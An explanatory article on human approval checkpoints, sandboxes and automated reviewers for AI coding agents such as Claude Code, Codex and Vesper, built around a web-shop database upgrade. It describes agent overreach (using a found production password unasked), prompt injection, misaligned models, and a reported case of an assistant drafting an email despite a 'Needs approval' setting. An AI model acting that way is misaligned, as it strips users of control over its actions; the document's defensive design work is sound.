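# Human approval checkpoints before AI agents change software environments

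## What an approval checkpoint is and where it sits

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a shell (a text interface for giving commands to a computer), a file editor or a browser. It can edit files, install software and restart services itself, whereas a chatbot can only give advice for someone else to carry out. An approval checkpoint is a point at which the agent stops and continues only if a person agrees. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, have approval checkpoints.

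Permission prompts, which stop the agent before an individual action, were long the usual default. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a default under which every file write and shell command waited for approval. Automated reviewers, separate models that approve or refuse actions in place of a person, have begun to replace these prompts. They have been the default on several Claude Code plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes them as an option in Codex.

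The word "checkpoint" has a second meaning in this field. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, a checkpoint is a restore point, a saved copy of the files that lets the user go back after an edit. This kind of checkpoint does not require anyone to approve a change, and restoring it generally does not reverse what a shell command did to a file.

### The agent loop

The model inside an agent can act on the computer only through the harness, an ordinary program that turns some of the model's text output into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a proposal for one action, such as reading a file or running a command. If the model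 returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message with no tool calls. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Most approval checkpoints sit between an agent's proposal of a tool call and its execution. Before running a call, the harness compares it with stored rules and the session's general setting. It then runs the call, holds it until a person answers, or refuses it. In Claude Code, the harness looks first for rules that forbid the call, then for rules that require asking a person, and then for allow rules, which let a class of tool calls run without asking. It applies the first rule that matches.

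The session continues after a reviewer rejects a tool call. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The reviewer may therefore need to review another proposed call.

The same documentation gives the example of an agent fixing some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, then runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network access. In that mode, the two test runs and the edit would each normally bring up a prompt, and the reads would not. This very small repair would therefore need three approvals, and a long task could need many more.

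### Stops in the harness and stops in the instructions

Some checkpoints exist only as instructions to the model. A user writes "wait until I have looked at this before you deploy", and the agent stops only if the model complies. A check in the harness is stronger because it applies to a call regardless of what the model has concluded about it. An instruction can also be lost when a conversation approaches the model's maximum length, because the harness then replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this.

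Codex combines written instructions with enforcement. Bolin explains that the harness adds a message to the prompt describing the agent's limits and when it should ask for permission. The operating system enforces the limits separately through a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's processes can read, write or reach over the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. In the June 2026 version, the defaults restrict writing to the project folder and temporary directories and turn off network access for commands. Requests to exceed those limits go to the user.

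Codex requests approval mainly when an action would cross the sandbox boundary, and work inside the sandbox proceeds without interruption. In Claude Code's Manual mode, approval depends more on the kind of action. The Codex design interrupts the user less, but it relies on a sandbox that covers only part of what the agent does. Bolin points out that the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools from other providers must enforce their own limits, though OpenAI's harness can also request approval for those calls when the tool declares that it has side effects.

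*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, argues for putting controls outside the model. A model with perfectly good aims can still carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it limits what it can do. An attacker who controls the model gains nothing if the layer beneath it blocks the action. An approval checkpoint provides this protection against an attacker only when the person reviewing the action rejects it.

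### The web shop

Suppose the owner of a small web shop asks an agent to upgrade the shop's database to a newer version. The agent works through a shell on the shop's server. The same server holds a settings file with the production password, which the live shop uses to open its database. The database contains a table of customers. The password and the customer table are both sensitive data, a term that covers passwords, access keys, personal records and confidential files.

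The request is ordinary, but even without an attacker, a careless upgrade could destroy the customer table or take the shop offline. The agent can also read the settings file, and possibly leak the password, without changing anything on the server.

### From inventory to verification

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides an agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. An approval process puts three more steps between the gathering and the action, which makes six:

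1. Inventory. The agent surveys the server without changing it. It finds out which database version is running, which programs depend on it and whether a recent backup exists.
2. Risk assessment. The agent, or a set of rules in the harness, works out what each planned change could damage. The blast radius of an action is everything that would be affected if it went wrong, and here it could include the checkout page and the customer table.
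3. Request. The agent puts the proposed change to the owner, ideally with the exact command, the expected effect and a way back.
4. Human decision. The owner agrees, refuses or asks for something different, and the change waits in the meantime.
5. Execution. The harness runs what the owner approved.
6. Verification. The agent checks that the new version works, that the shop can still take orders and that the customer table is complete.

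The later steps depend heavily on the earlier ones. If the inventory omits a second program that uses the same database, the request will understate what the change could damage, and the owner may read it carefully and still approve something harmful.

OpenClaw's *healthcheck skill* is a real workflow that follows nearly the same order. OpenClaw is an agent that people run as a personal assistant on their own machines, and the skill is a file of instructions for making those machines more secure. In the April 2026 version, the agent asks once for permission to run read-only checks. It then determines the operating system, its own privileges, how the user connects to the machine and whether there are backups. It asks how much risk the user is willing to accept only after it has this context.

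The agent must then show the user a plan before it changes anything. The plan must include the exact commands, how to reverse the changes, and what could lock the user out. The user can choose guided execution with approval at each step, the plan alone, only the critical fixes, or a copy of the commands for later. During execution, the agent explains the impact of each command and stops if the output is unexpected. Afterwards, it rechecks the firewall, the open ports and the remote connection.

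The file also lists nine kinds of action that always require explicit approval. Eight are changes, such as adding firewall rules, installing software or creating scheduled tasks. The ninth is access to sensitive files or credentials, so in the web shop the agent would have to ask before opening the settings file. OpenClaw's *healthcheck*, a shorter version in circulation in September 2026, keeps the rule about asking before changes and bans printing secrets outright.

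However, all of this is text written for the model. The file cannot block a command, so if the model skips a confirmation, any remaining protection has to come from the harness and the sandbox.

### Permission prompts and plan approval

A permission prompt covers a single tool call, so the owner of the web shop sees one command and decides whether to allow it. Plan approval covers all the proposed work, and the owner gives it before any of that work begins.

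Claude Code's plan mode serves as an approval checkpoint. The agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and in most configurations it can't make edits until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and leave the remaining decisions to an automated reviewer, approve it but review each edit individually, or send the agent back to planning. With the automated reviewer on, the plan may be the last decision a person makes. Approval also switches the session to a new permission mode, which determines when the harness pauses for further approval.

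Plans and permission prompts expose different mistakes. The shop's owner can tell from the plan that the agent means to upgrade the live database without first trying the upgrade on a copy, which would be hard to work out from individual commands. A permission prompt can show that a command is about to delete the wrong folder, a detail the plan would probably leave out. OpenClaw's guided option uses both plans and prompts.

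Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way, so these rates are not a reliable measure of how carefully users review plans and prompts.

### Why an agent might take a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from spring 2026, distinguishes four reasons:

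- Overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but it takes an action beyond what the user authorised.
- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges the blast radius, for example because it takes a shared database for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: instructions that somebody has planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
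- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic tuned its automated reviewer to catch overreach and honest mistakes because its internal testing had produced specific examples of both. It wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, although it evaluates every model for misalignment before release. That statement should carry only the weight of a developer's judgement of its own models at one point in a fast-moving year.

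Overreach is hard to catch because it doesn't look hostile. If the database upgrade fails because the agent's account lacks a privilege, the agent might propose to log in with the production password it found in the settings file. The command would work and serve the task, but the owner never agreed to this use of the password. Rashidi's survey cites a measurement in which agents took harmless-looking but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and none of the access-control papers in the survey addressed the problem.

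Anthropic's answer to all four causes is to block the action. A person at an approval checkpoint can do that without knowing the cause, but the information they need to see the danger depends on it. With overreach, the owner has to remember what they authorised, which they are best placed to know. An honest mistake is harder to catch because the agent is wrong about some fact about the server and will probably repeat the error in its request. To spot a prompt injection, the owner would want to know where the idea for the action came from, which a bare command does not show. If the model is misaligned, the owner also cannot assume that the agent's explanation of the command is true.

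## Taking inventory of the environment before acting

An inventory gives the agent facts about one particular environment. The model's training may cover how people usually upgrade a database, but without an inventory the agent has to guess whether this server takes live orders and when somebody last backed it up.

### What the agent needs to know

The agent should first check which machine it is on. A developer may have one terminal window open on a test server and another on the live server, and the same command works in both. OpenClaw's host-security skill also has the agent check whether it is inside a container, an isolated environment that shares the host's operating system. Changes inside a container often disappear when someone rebuilds it, so an agent that misses this may report a repair that doesn't last. The agent should also check which account it is using, because administrator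 rights let a mistake spread across the whole machine, while a change attempted without them may fail halfway through.

The agent next lists the programs running on the machine, the network ports they listen on and any scheduled tasks. An agent that skips this step may restart a service without realising that another program depends on it.

The names of shared resources can be misleading. A database called "orders_test" may look disposable while a colleague relies on it for a trial of the billing system. Open connections from other accounts or machines are better evidence of whether it is in use than its name. People can also share an agent. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook*, a checklist for human operators who want to open an installation to remote users, includes a "pre-flight inventory" in which the operator records every messaging channel, which agents outsiders can reach, and those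 agents' credentials and tools. Under the runbook, if several people can message one agent, they are treated as sharing its authority to use tools.

On a machine that holds source code, the agent should check for uncommitted work. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, can restore versions committed, or saved, to its history. Uncommitted edits may exist only in the working folder, and resetting that folder can erase them permanently.

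Backups determine whether a mistake is recoverable. The agent needs to know whether a backup exists, how old it is and whether anyone has tried restoring from it. A backup that nobody has tested can lead the agent and the owner to treat a permanent change as reversible.

Finally, the agent needs to know how the user connects to the server. If the user connects only through SSH, a standard method of remote login, a careless firewall change can lock out both the user and the agent, and neither could then undo it remotely. OpenClaw's skill therefore forbids changes to remote access until the agent has confirmed how the user connects.

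The agent can discover much of this itself. The April 2026 version of the skill lists ten facts about the machine and its use, and the agent should try to infer the first five before asking. Once the user has allowed read-only checks, it should ask only about what it can't infer or verify. OpenClaw's shorter September version also limits questions to missing facts. This spares the user a long questionnaire, but some of the answers will be guesses. If the agent can't establish the machine's role or identity, it must limit itself to recommendations.

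### Ways of looking without changing

The simplest way to keep a survey harmless is to tell the model not to change anything, as OpenClaw's skill does. Several products add software limits, which vary in what they cover.

Claude Code's plan mode combines an instruction to the model with a block on file edits, which the harness enforces in most sessions. Shell commands can also change files, so they need separate treatment. According to Anthropic's documentation, an automated reviewer judges most of them by default where that feature is available. Otherwise, the user is asked to approve commands outside a built-in read-only set. A command that changes something can therefore still run during planning if the reviewer or the user approves it.

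Another exception applies to interactive terminal sessions in which the user has made the "bypass permissions" setting available. In these sessions, the harness doesn't hold back edits during planning, and most shell commands run without going through the reviewer or triggering a prompt. Preventing changes then depends mainly on the model following its instructions.

Codex's read-only mode relies on the operating system to block writes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a mode in which the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. The sandbox also covers programs a command starts, so a test runner or package installer can't write anywhere the original command couldn't. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a related built-in profile that keeps local command execution read-only. Under these limits, a write fails even if the model misclassified the command as read-only.

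Even with a read-only disk, an agent that can reach a database over a network may be able to delete records there. Codex prevents this by turning off network access for commands by default, but that may also stop the agent from checking the database's version. A read-only database account would let it check safely.

Infrastructure tools offer dry runs, which calculate the effect of a change without making it. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud resources, takes a written description of what should exist. Its plan command compares the description with Terraform's records and the current state of the resources, then lists what it would create, alter or destroy. The list can reveal that an apparently small edit would replace a database. Some values appear as "known after apply" because the cloud provider will assign them only when the change happens.

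Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, has a diff command that compares a live configuration with the result of a proposed change. The server processes the proposal as a trial request and doesn't store the result.

In both tools, the trial command does not make the change, but an agent can still run the command that does straight afterwards. With Terraform, the owner can prevent this by giving the agent an account that cannot alter the cloud resources, since the plan command mostly needs to read them. This is harder with Kubernetes, which requires the same permissions for a trial request as for the real one. An agent that can run the diff can usually make the change too, so any safeguard has to be in the harness.

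Even a diagnostic command may alter the machine. The September version of OpenClaw's skill warns that the ordinary form of the "doctor" command can copy old settings and migrate stored data even when no repair is requested, so the agent must use a check-only option. The skill accepts that read-only checks may still leave logs or cache records. However, OpenClaw's runbook for human operators lists the ordinary form of "doctor" among the checks to run before opening access.

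### Wazuh's workflow from question to repair

Vesper is an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs installations of Wazuh, a security-monitoring platform. In Wazuh, small programs on an organisation's machines send reports to a central manager, and an indexer stores the results for searching. Wazuh's *The Vesper agent* documents a workflow in which software, as well as instructions, separates inspecting an installation from changing it.

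The user selects an installation, writes a question and sets a switch to Look or Fix. Look is the default for a conversation started on Vesper's Agent page. In a look-only run, the harness leaves the command tool out of the set it gives the model, so the model cannot propose a shell command. The model can query Wazuh's own interfaces and request a fixed set of readings from the connector, a program on the customer's side. These readings include a file, the end of a log and the state of a service. The connector reads files only in the Wazuh components' directories and withholds secrets. After the user sends the message, not even an administrator can expand what that run is allowed to do.

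A user might ask why one machine has stopped reporting. If the symptom matches one of Vesper's written troubleshooting procedures, the agent names the procedure and requests its checks together before interpreting the results. If the evidence doesn't fit, the agent investigates in its own way. In an installation with several servers, each reading from the manager shows which server it came from. This helps prevent the agent from reading one server's configuration and accidentally trying to repair another.

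To act on the diagnosis, the user switches to Fix and sends another message. An administrator must have started the conversation, and the host must allow shell commands, which it doesn't by default. The installation's mode then determines what happens to a proposed change. Read only mode refuses it, Manual mode holds it for an administrator, and Auto mode applies it immediately unless it would permanently destroy something. In every mode, Vesper refuses a short list of catastrophic operations, such as reformatting a disk.

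All three modes allow commands that only read, so Vesper has to distinguish them from commands that make changes. It treats a fixed set of diagnostic commands as reading and everything else as a change. A file search counts as reading unless it includes an option to delete the files it finds. Three common utilities that people mostly use for reading always count as changes because each can run other code. A harmless command that Wazuh left off the list has to wait in Manual mode and can't run at all in Read only mode. Blocking only known dangerous commands would let through any that Wazuh had missed.

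When an administrator approves a change, Vesper sends exactly the proposed command to the target server and resumes the run with the result. If the administrator dismisses the change, the agent receives the refusal and can revise its plan.

The run ends with a report in a fixed format that covers the diagnosis, the cause if known, whether the agent changed anything, whether it checked the change and what remains to be done. Vesper compares parts of this report with the record of the run. If the agent quotes a line of evidence that doesn't appear in the relevant output, Vesper marks it "Unverified". If the agent claims to have checked a repair but the record contains no successful reading of the host after the last change, the reply ends with "Applied, not verified." This check is fairly weak, because a successful reading needn't concern what the agent repaired.

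According to Wazuh's *Changes and approvals*, Vesper's service enforces the look-only limit, the administrator requirement and the modes, while the switch for shell commands is in the connector's settings on the customer's host. If the customer leaves the switch off, the agent can't change the installation, so the customer doesn't have to trust Vesper's classification of commands. Once the switch is on, commands run as root, the account with full control of the machine.

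### An inventory for the web shop

Before proposing the database upgrade, the web shop's agent might produce the inventory below. It labels a finding "observed" if a tool's output directly supports it, and "inferred" if the agent concluded it from indirect evidence.

| Question | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine is this? | A Linux server named "shop-prod", not a container | Observed |
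| Which account is the agent using? | "deploy", without administrator rights | Observed |
| Which database is running? | PostgreSQL 14 | Observed |
| Is it live or a test copy? | Live, judging by the server's name and recent purchases in the website's log | Inferred |
| What is connected to it now? | The shop's website | Observed |
| Does anything else use it? | Probably a stock report, judging by the name of a nightly task | Inferred |
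| Is there uncommitted work? | Two edited files in the website's code folder | Observed |
| Is there a backup? | A backup file dated last night | Observed |
| Can the owner restore from it? | No record of a test | Unknown |
| How many customer records are there? | The agent's account can't query the table | Unknown |
| How does the owner connect? | Through SSH, judging by the login history | Inferred |

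Before the upgrade, the agent should find out whether the backup works and how many customer records there are. It could propose restoring the backup to a separate copy of the database, which would test the backup and provide somewhere to rehearse the upgrade. It needs the record count so that it can check afterwards that none are missing. The production password in the settings file might let the agent count the records itself, but the owner hasn't authorised that, so it can ask the owner to run the count.

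The agent should also ask whether the stock report uses the database. If it does, the owner may need to update the report or reschedule the work. An agent that lists the report as a dependency without asking, or leaves it out because the evidence is weak, takes that decision away from the owner. The agent should also ask who is working on the two edited files before it touches the code folder.

PostgreSQL's upgrade program has a check option that tests the old and new installations for compatibility without changing any data. The new version must be on the server before the check can run, so the agent would need approval for the installation first, and the check would come partway through the work.

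The model assigns the labels itself, so it may label a guess "observed". Attaching the relevant output to each observed line would let the owner check it, and software could compare the two automatically, much as Vesper does with quoted evidence. Inferences are harder to check this way, so the agent should at least give its reason for each one, as the table does.

### How an inventory can mislead

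An inventory describes the environment at the moment the agent looked. If the shop's owner reads the request in the evening and approves it the next morning, a colleague may have edited more files or the overnight backup may have failed. Vesper could have the same problem, because its runs ask to continue after ten minutes of working time, but waiting for an administrator doesn't count towards that limit. Recent messages also carry over into the next run, so a user can write "now fix it" about a diagnosis that is out of date. Vesper checks the installation's mode again before each command, which keeps the permissions current but not the diagnosis. The agent can reduce this risk by repeating, just before it acts, the few readings that the change depends on.

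The survey also covers only what the agent's account can see. On Linux, an ordinary account can list open network ports but often can't identify other users' programs behind them. The usual command for listing scheduled tasks shows only one user's tasks, so "No scheduled tasks found" may mean only that the "deploy" account has none. A list of current connections would probably miss an accounting program on another machine that connects to the shop's database once a month. The agent should report these limits, and the September version of OpenClaw's skill calls for a list of what the agent could not check.

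More access would fill some of these gaps, but it would also expose more sensitive data to the agent.

A model may misinterpret even an accurate reading. Programs return a numerical code when they finish, and a code other than zero usually signals failure. But OpenClaw's checking-only option can return 1 just because it has found problems to report. A model might conclude that the check had broken and discard useful findings, so the September skill includes an instruction to read the report and continue with the other checks. Such an instruction helps only with mistakes its author anticipated.

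### Giving the reviewer the same facts

The same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the state of the environment. Resetting a Git folder can erase a day's edits, but loses nothing if everyone has committed their work. Anthropic addressed this by giving Claude Code's automated reviewer the repository's current Git status before commands that could discard uncommitted work. For commands that upload code, the reviewer also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since an upload that may be routine in the team's private repository could be a leak in a public one.

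Anthropic added this context after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. The reviewer missed fewer attacks afterwards. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to the extra information about the environment, but it counts new rules for handling data as part of that information, so the test doesn't show how much the facts about the repository alone helped.

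A human reviewer needs these facts too. On installations with several servers, Vesper's proposals name the server where the command would run. In the web shop, a request to restart the database could include the website's open connections and the time of the stock report, so that the owner can choose a time when the restart would do less harm.

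## Assessing risk and deciding which actions need approval

Once the agent has its inventory, the agent or the harness must decide which planned actions a person needs to see. If the harness asks about everything, people start approving without reading, but if it asks too rarely, an irreversible mistake can get through. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common solution, which is to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them (reversibility) and how much damage they would do if wrong (impact).

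### Reversibility and impact

An action that is easy to undo can still do damage. If an agent stops a web shop's database, the owner can restart it in a minute, but customers can't order in the meantime. Deleting a temporary file is permanent, but nobody will miss it. The need for approval is clearest when an action is both permanent and damaging, such as deleting the customer table when no backup works. An edit to a text file under version control is usually neither, so it can go ahead without approval.

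Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Restoring last night's backup would bring back the customer table, but the shop would lose every order it had taken since. An agent that labels the change "reversible" because a backup exists has left out that loss.

Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for developers, also considers where a change is made and how quickly it affects users or systems. Editing a project's introductory text file has little effect, but an equally short edit to the files that control automated builds affects every build that uses them. Microsoft treats those files, along with infrastructure and security folders, as high risk by default and calls them "small diff, big consequence" areas. Speed matters because a change that takes effect slowly leaves time for someone to notice a mistake.

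Developers who use agents also seem to consider whether an action fits the task, which a scheme based on reversibility and impact leaves out. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where the agent was running. If the agent tidied up the shop's product descriptions during the database upgrade, the edits would be harmless and easy to undo, but the owner wouldn't have asked for them.

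### The order of the rules

In Huang and Zhou's scheme, the harness first checks the rules that refuse an action, and nothing later can override them. It then checks the allow rules for low-risk actions. Anything that matches neither set goes to a person.

Suppose the shop has a rule that allows all commands that use the database client and another that refuses commands that delete a database. A command that deletes a database through the client matches both rules. The harness checks the refusal rule first, so it blocks the command. If it checked the allow rule first, the command would run.

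Commands that match no rule go to a person, including those that nobody thought of when writing the rules. If these commands ran by default, any harmful command missing from the refusal list would run without review. When a person decides instead, leaving a safe command off the allow list only causes an unnecessary prompt. Claude Code also has an intermediate set of rules that always require a prompt, so the owner can allow most database commands and still review the ones that alter tables.

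The order doesn't help if the categories are poor. Huang and Zhou warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is hard to maintain. They present the scheme as a design pattern and don't measure how many harmful actions it stops.

### Three schemes in use

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files while the user watches or steps in. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe its action guard, which checks every action before the agent takes it. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent needs the user's approval to upload a file, which is always irreversible, but can scroll down a page, which never is, without asking. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe" because one button opens a menu and another places an order.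 For "maybe" actions, a separate language model decides whether the user has to approve.

The fixed labels are predictable and take little work to apply. The system relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, only when the type of action doesn't determine whether approval is needed. The labels record an action's reversibility but not its impact.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought adding an item to the shopping cart was too low-risk to need approval. Two thought the number of approvals was right, and two preferred more than were strictly needed. Participants endorsed approvals for making payments, sending emails and taking out subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve plan changes they had requested themselves. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common these views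 are, but their disagreement over the same pizza order suggests that no single threshold will suit everyone.

Amazon Web Services' design guidance page *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions also proceed, but the operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval.

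The middle tier lets the operator react without holding up the work, but it protects them only if they read the notice while they can still undo the action. Taken literally, the top tier includes every irreversible action, even deleting a temporary file, so an organisation would need to set some minimum impact. AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act, since a classification that exists only in reference documents can't block an action. It also warns that unclear criteria let some high-risk actions run while low-risk ones wait for review.

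PegasusAI Studio is a web service through which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. It uses a file's location to decide whether the agent needs approval to change it. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pegasus AI Studio* that the agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without approval, but always needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder. This is because the home folder holds the agent's configuration and the shell profile, a file of commands that runs when a terminal session starts. By changing either, an agent could loosen the permissions that are supposed to limit it.

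Submitting a workflow, which sends its jobs to the shared machines, also always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. This is probably because it uses computing time that other people need. Reading needs no approval, which keeps diagnosis fast. In one case, two attempts to reconstruct an image of a black hole failed because some of the required software images were missing. The agent worked out the cause from the logs, rebuilt the software images with the user's approval and resubmitted the job. The third run succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. The developers chose this case themselves, but it shows that a few well-placed approvals needn't slow a repair much.

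Thareja and colleagues have kept the remaining approvals. Before letting the agent take another type of action unattended, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, they want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. Studio records what happens after each failed run to collect that evidence, but when they wrote, it had not gathered any user feedback for evaluation.

### Whose judgement the rules express

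In all three schemes, a developer or an organisation makes the initial classification, and users may disagree with it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel agency and be too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details. The paper therefore surveys 21 proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, for permission systems that individual users can influence.

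For each proposal, they recorded how users state what they want, how the system turns this into rules, and how it enforces the rules when the agent acts. Twelve proposals tried to spare users the work of writing rules, mostly by accepting ordinary language or by having a model predict the rules from the task. Eleven expressed the rules in a formal notation, which is less ambiguous. Twelve enforced the rules deterministically, either with ordinary software or by asking the user, so that a model doesn't decide whether an action is allowed.

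None of the 21 proposals achieved all three aims. Ease of use and formal precision conflict somewhat, because a sentence like "don't touch anything important" is easy to write but hard to convert into an exact rule. Michael and Roesner still think all three can be achieved together, since several proposals already achieve two. They also found that only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. With the others, a user who misjudged an action at the start couldn't count on being able to correct the decision.

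They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. All except ChatGPT's agent mode asked the user for approval at least some of the time. Agent mode works in a remote browser, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for it. The agent opened Gmail there without asking for permission, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

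The agents did not always behave as their settings indicated. Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. The browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The user had chosen to require approval and could only be sure of preventing this by blocking the tool, although skipping approval may be sensible for a draft, which is easy to delete. In Codex, by contrast, the automated reviewer was off by default and had a visible switch, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

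Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial products tend to offer either frequent approval prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely see or control. They tested only five products from two companies, in the spring and early summer of 2026, and couldn't inspect the code.

### When asking pays

The benefit of asking can be compared with its cost. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c the cost of the interruption. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it does ask, the owner pays c every time and still suffers the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, which adds (1 − q) × p × L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

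c + (1 − q) × p × L < p × L

which simplifies to

**q × p × L > c**

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is harmful (p = 0.0001), the harm would take 200 hours to repair, the reviewer catches every harmful action (q = 1), and a prompt takes half a minute. The expected benefit of asking is 0.0001 × 200 hours, or 1.2 minutes. This is more than the half minute the prompt takes, so the agent should ask, even though the action is almost certainly fine.

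Assuming q = 1 means assuming the reviewer catches every harmful action, and reviewers in practice have been measured catching fewer. With the other numbers unchanged, asking for approval is no longer worthwhile once the reviewer catches fewer than about 42% of harmful actions.

An edit to a file under version control might be wrong one time in 100 but take only ten minutes to put right. Asking first saves at most 0.1 minutes on average, so a half-minute prompt isn't worth it, even though this action is a hundred times more likely to be wrong than the one above. This explains why reversibility matters so much in the schemes. If the owner can undo an action before it has affected anyone, the loss is limited to the time it takes to undo it.

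The cost c can be much larger than the time it takes to read a prompt. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) covers clarifying questions rather than approvals, but its breakdown of their cost applies to both: a fee for submitting the question, a fee for the person's answer, and a charge for each period the task waits. If waiting for the shop's owner adds the equivalent of one minute, c rises to 1.5 minutes and the first example no longer justifies a prompt. A notice after the fact, or one approval covering several related actions, might still be worthwhile.

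Expected loss also doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a small, certain loss. The inequality treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 200 hours as equal to a certain loss of 1.2 minutes, but the owner of a small shop may reasonably see them differently. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, adds a test for this. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the loss from holding back and stays within a fixed limit, and if the probability of a loss above that limit is small enough. The agent can also gather more information first when this is worthwhile. In the web shop, a quick check that the backup restores properly could reduce L enough to change the decision.

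The inequality also looks at one action at a time, whereas mistakes can build on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by treating a as the share of actions that run without review. With a review cost of r and a basic expected harm of h for each unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

(1 − a) × r + a × h × (1 + βa)

where β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the answer is all or nothing: review everything when h exceeds r, and nothing when it is lower. If errors spread, some review can pay even when h is lower than r. In the book's example, h is a third of r and the cheapest arrangement is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes that all actions carry the same basic risk, so it gives a share but can't say which fifth to review. That still requires sorting.

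None of these formulas gives a value for p. Nobody knows whether a particular database command has a one-in-10,000 or a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, and an agent that has misunderstood the server will probably underestimate the chance. The arithmetic is most useful when a tenfold error in p would not change the answer. The version-controlled edit would not justify a prompt even if p doubled or tripled, but for the 200-hour loss, a fall in p to one in 25,000 would be enough to reverse the answer.

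### Sorting the web shop's upgrade

The table below sorts five steps of the upgrade into run, notify and ask. It assumes the owner has given the agent a way to carry out each step, because the agent's "deploy" account lacks administrator rights and can't query the customer table.

| Step | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | Run, but ask before opening the file with the password | Reading changes nothing, but the password is sensitive |
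| Take a backup | Notify | It leaves the database intact and makes later steps safer |
| Stop the service | Ask | It is easy to undo, but customers notice at once |
| Migrate the tables | Ask | A failure could damage live data, and going back may lose orders |
| Delete the old copy | Ask separately, after verification | It is permanent and removes the way back |

The agent needs to read the database's ordinary configuration to plan the upgrade, and the owner would learn very little from a prompt for each file. The agent should ask before opening the settings file that contains the production password, because it doesn't need the password to find out which version is running.

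Even a backup carries risks, because it creates a second copy of the customer table and could fill the disk. A notice that gives the backup's location and size lets the owner deal with both. Notice alone is enough only if the backup stays in the usual protected folder. Sending it to an outside storage service would need approval. The three schemes would probably treat this step differently. Magentic-UI's approach could leave the decision to the judging model, AWS's tiers would allow the backup with or without a notice, and PegasusAI Studio's rule would depend on whether the backup folder is inside the project.

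Stopping the service is the step whose reversibility is most misleading. The agent can restart the database, but it can't recover the orders customers abandoned during the outage. The owner also knows things the agent may not, such as whether a sale starts at noon.

Migrating the tables, which means converting them for the new version, could cause the largest loss while the work is under way. The size of the loss depends on the earlier steps. If someone has tested the backup and closed the shop to new orders, a failed migration delays the work by some hours. If nobody has tested the backup, the shop could lose the whole customer table.

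Keeping the old copy of the database from before the migration gives the owner a quick way to go back. The agent should not delete it until the agent has verified the new version and the owner has seen the shop work normally for a while. Deletion is rarely urgent because the old copy only takes up disk space, so the agent should ask first even if the chance of a mistake is tiny.

### Why the sorting fails

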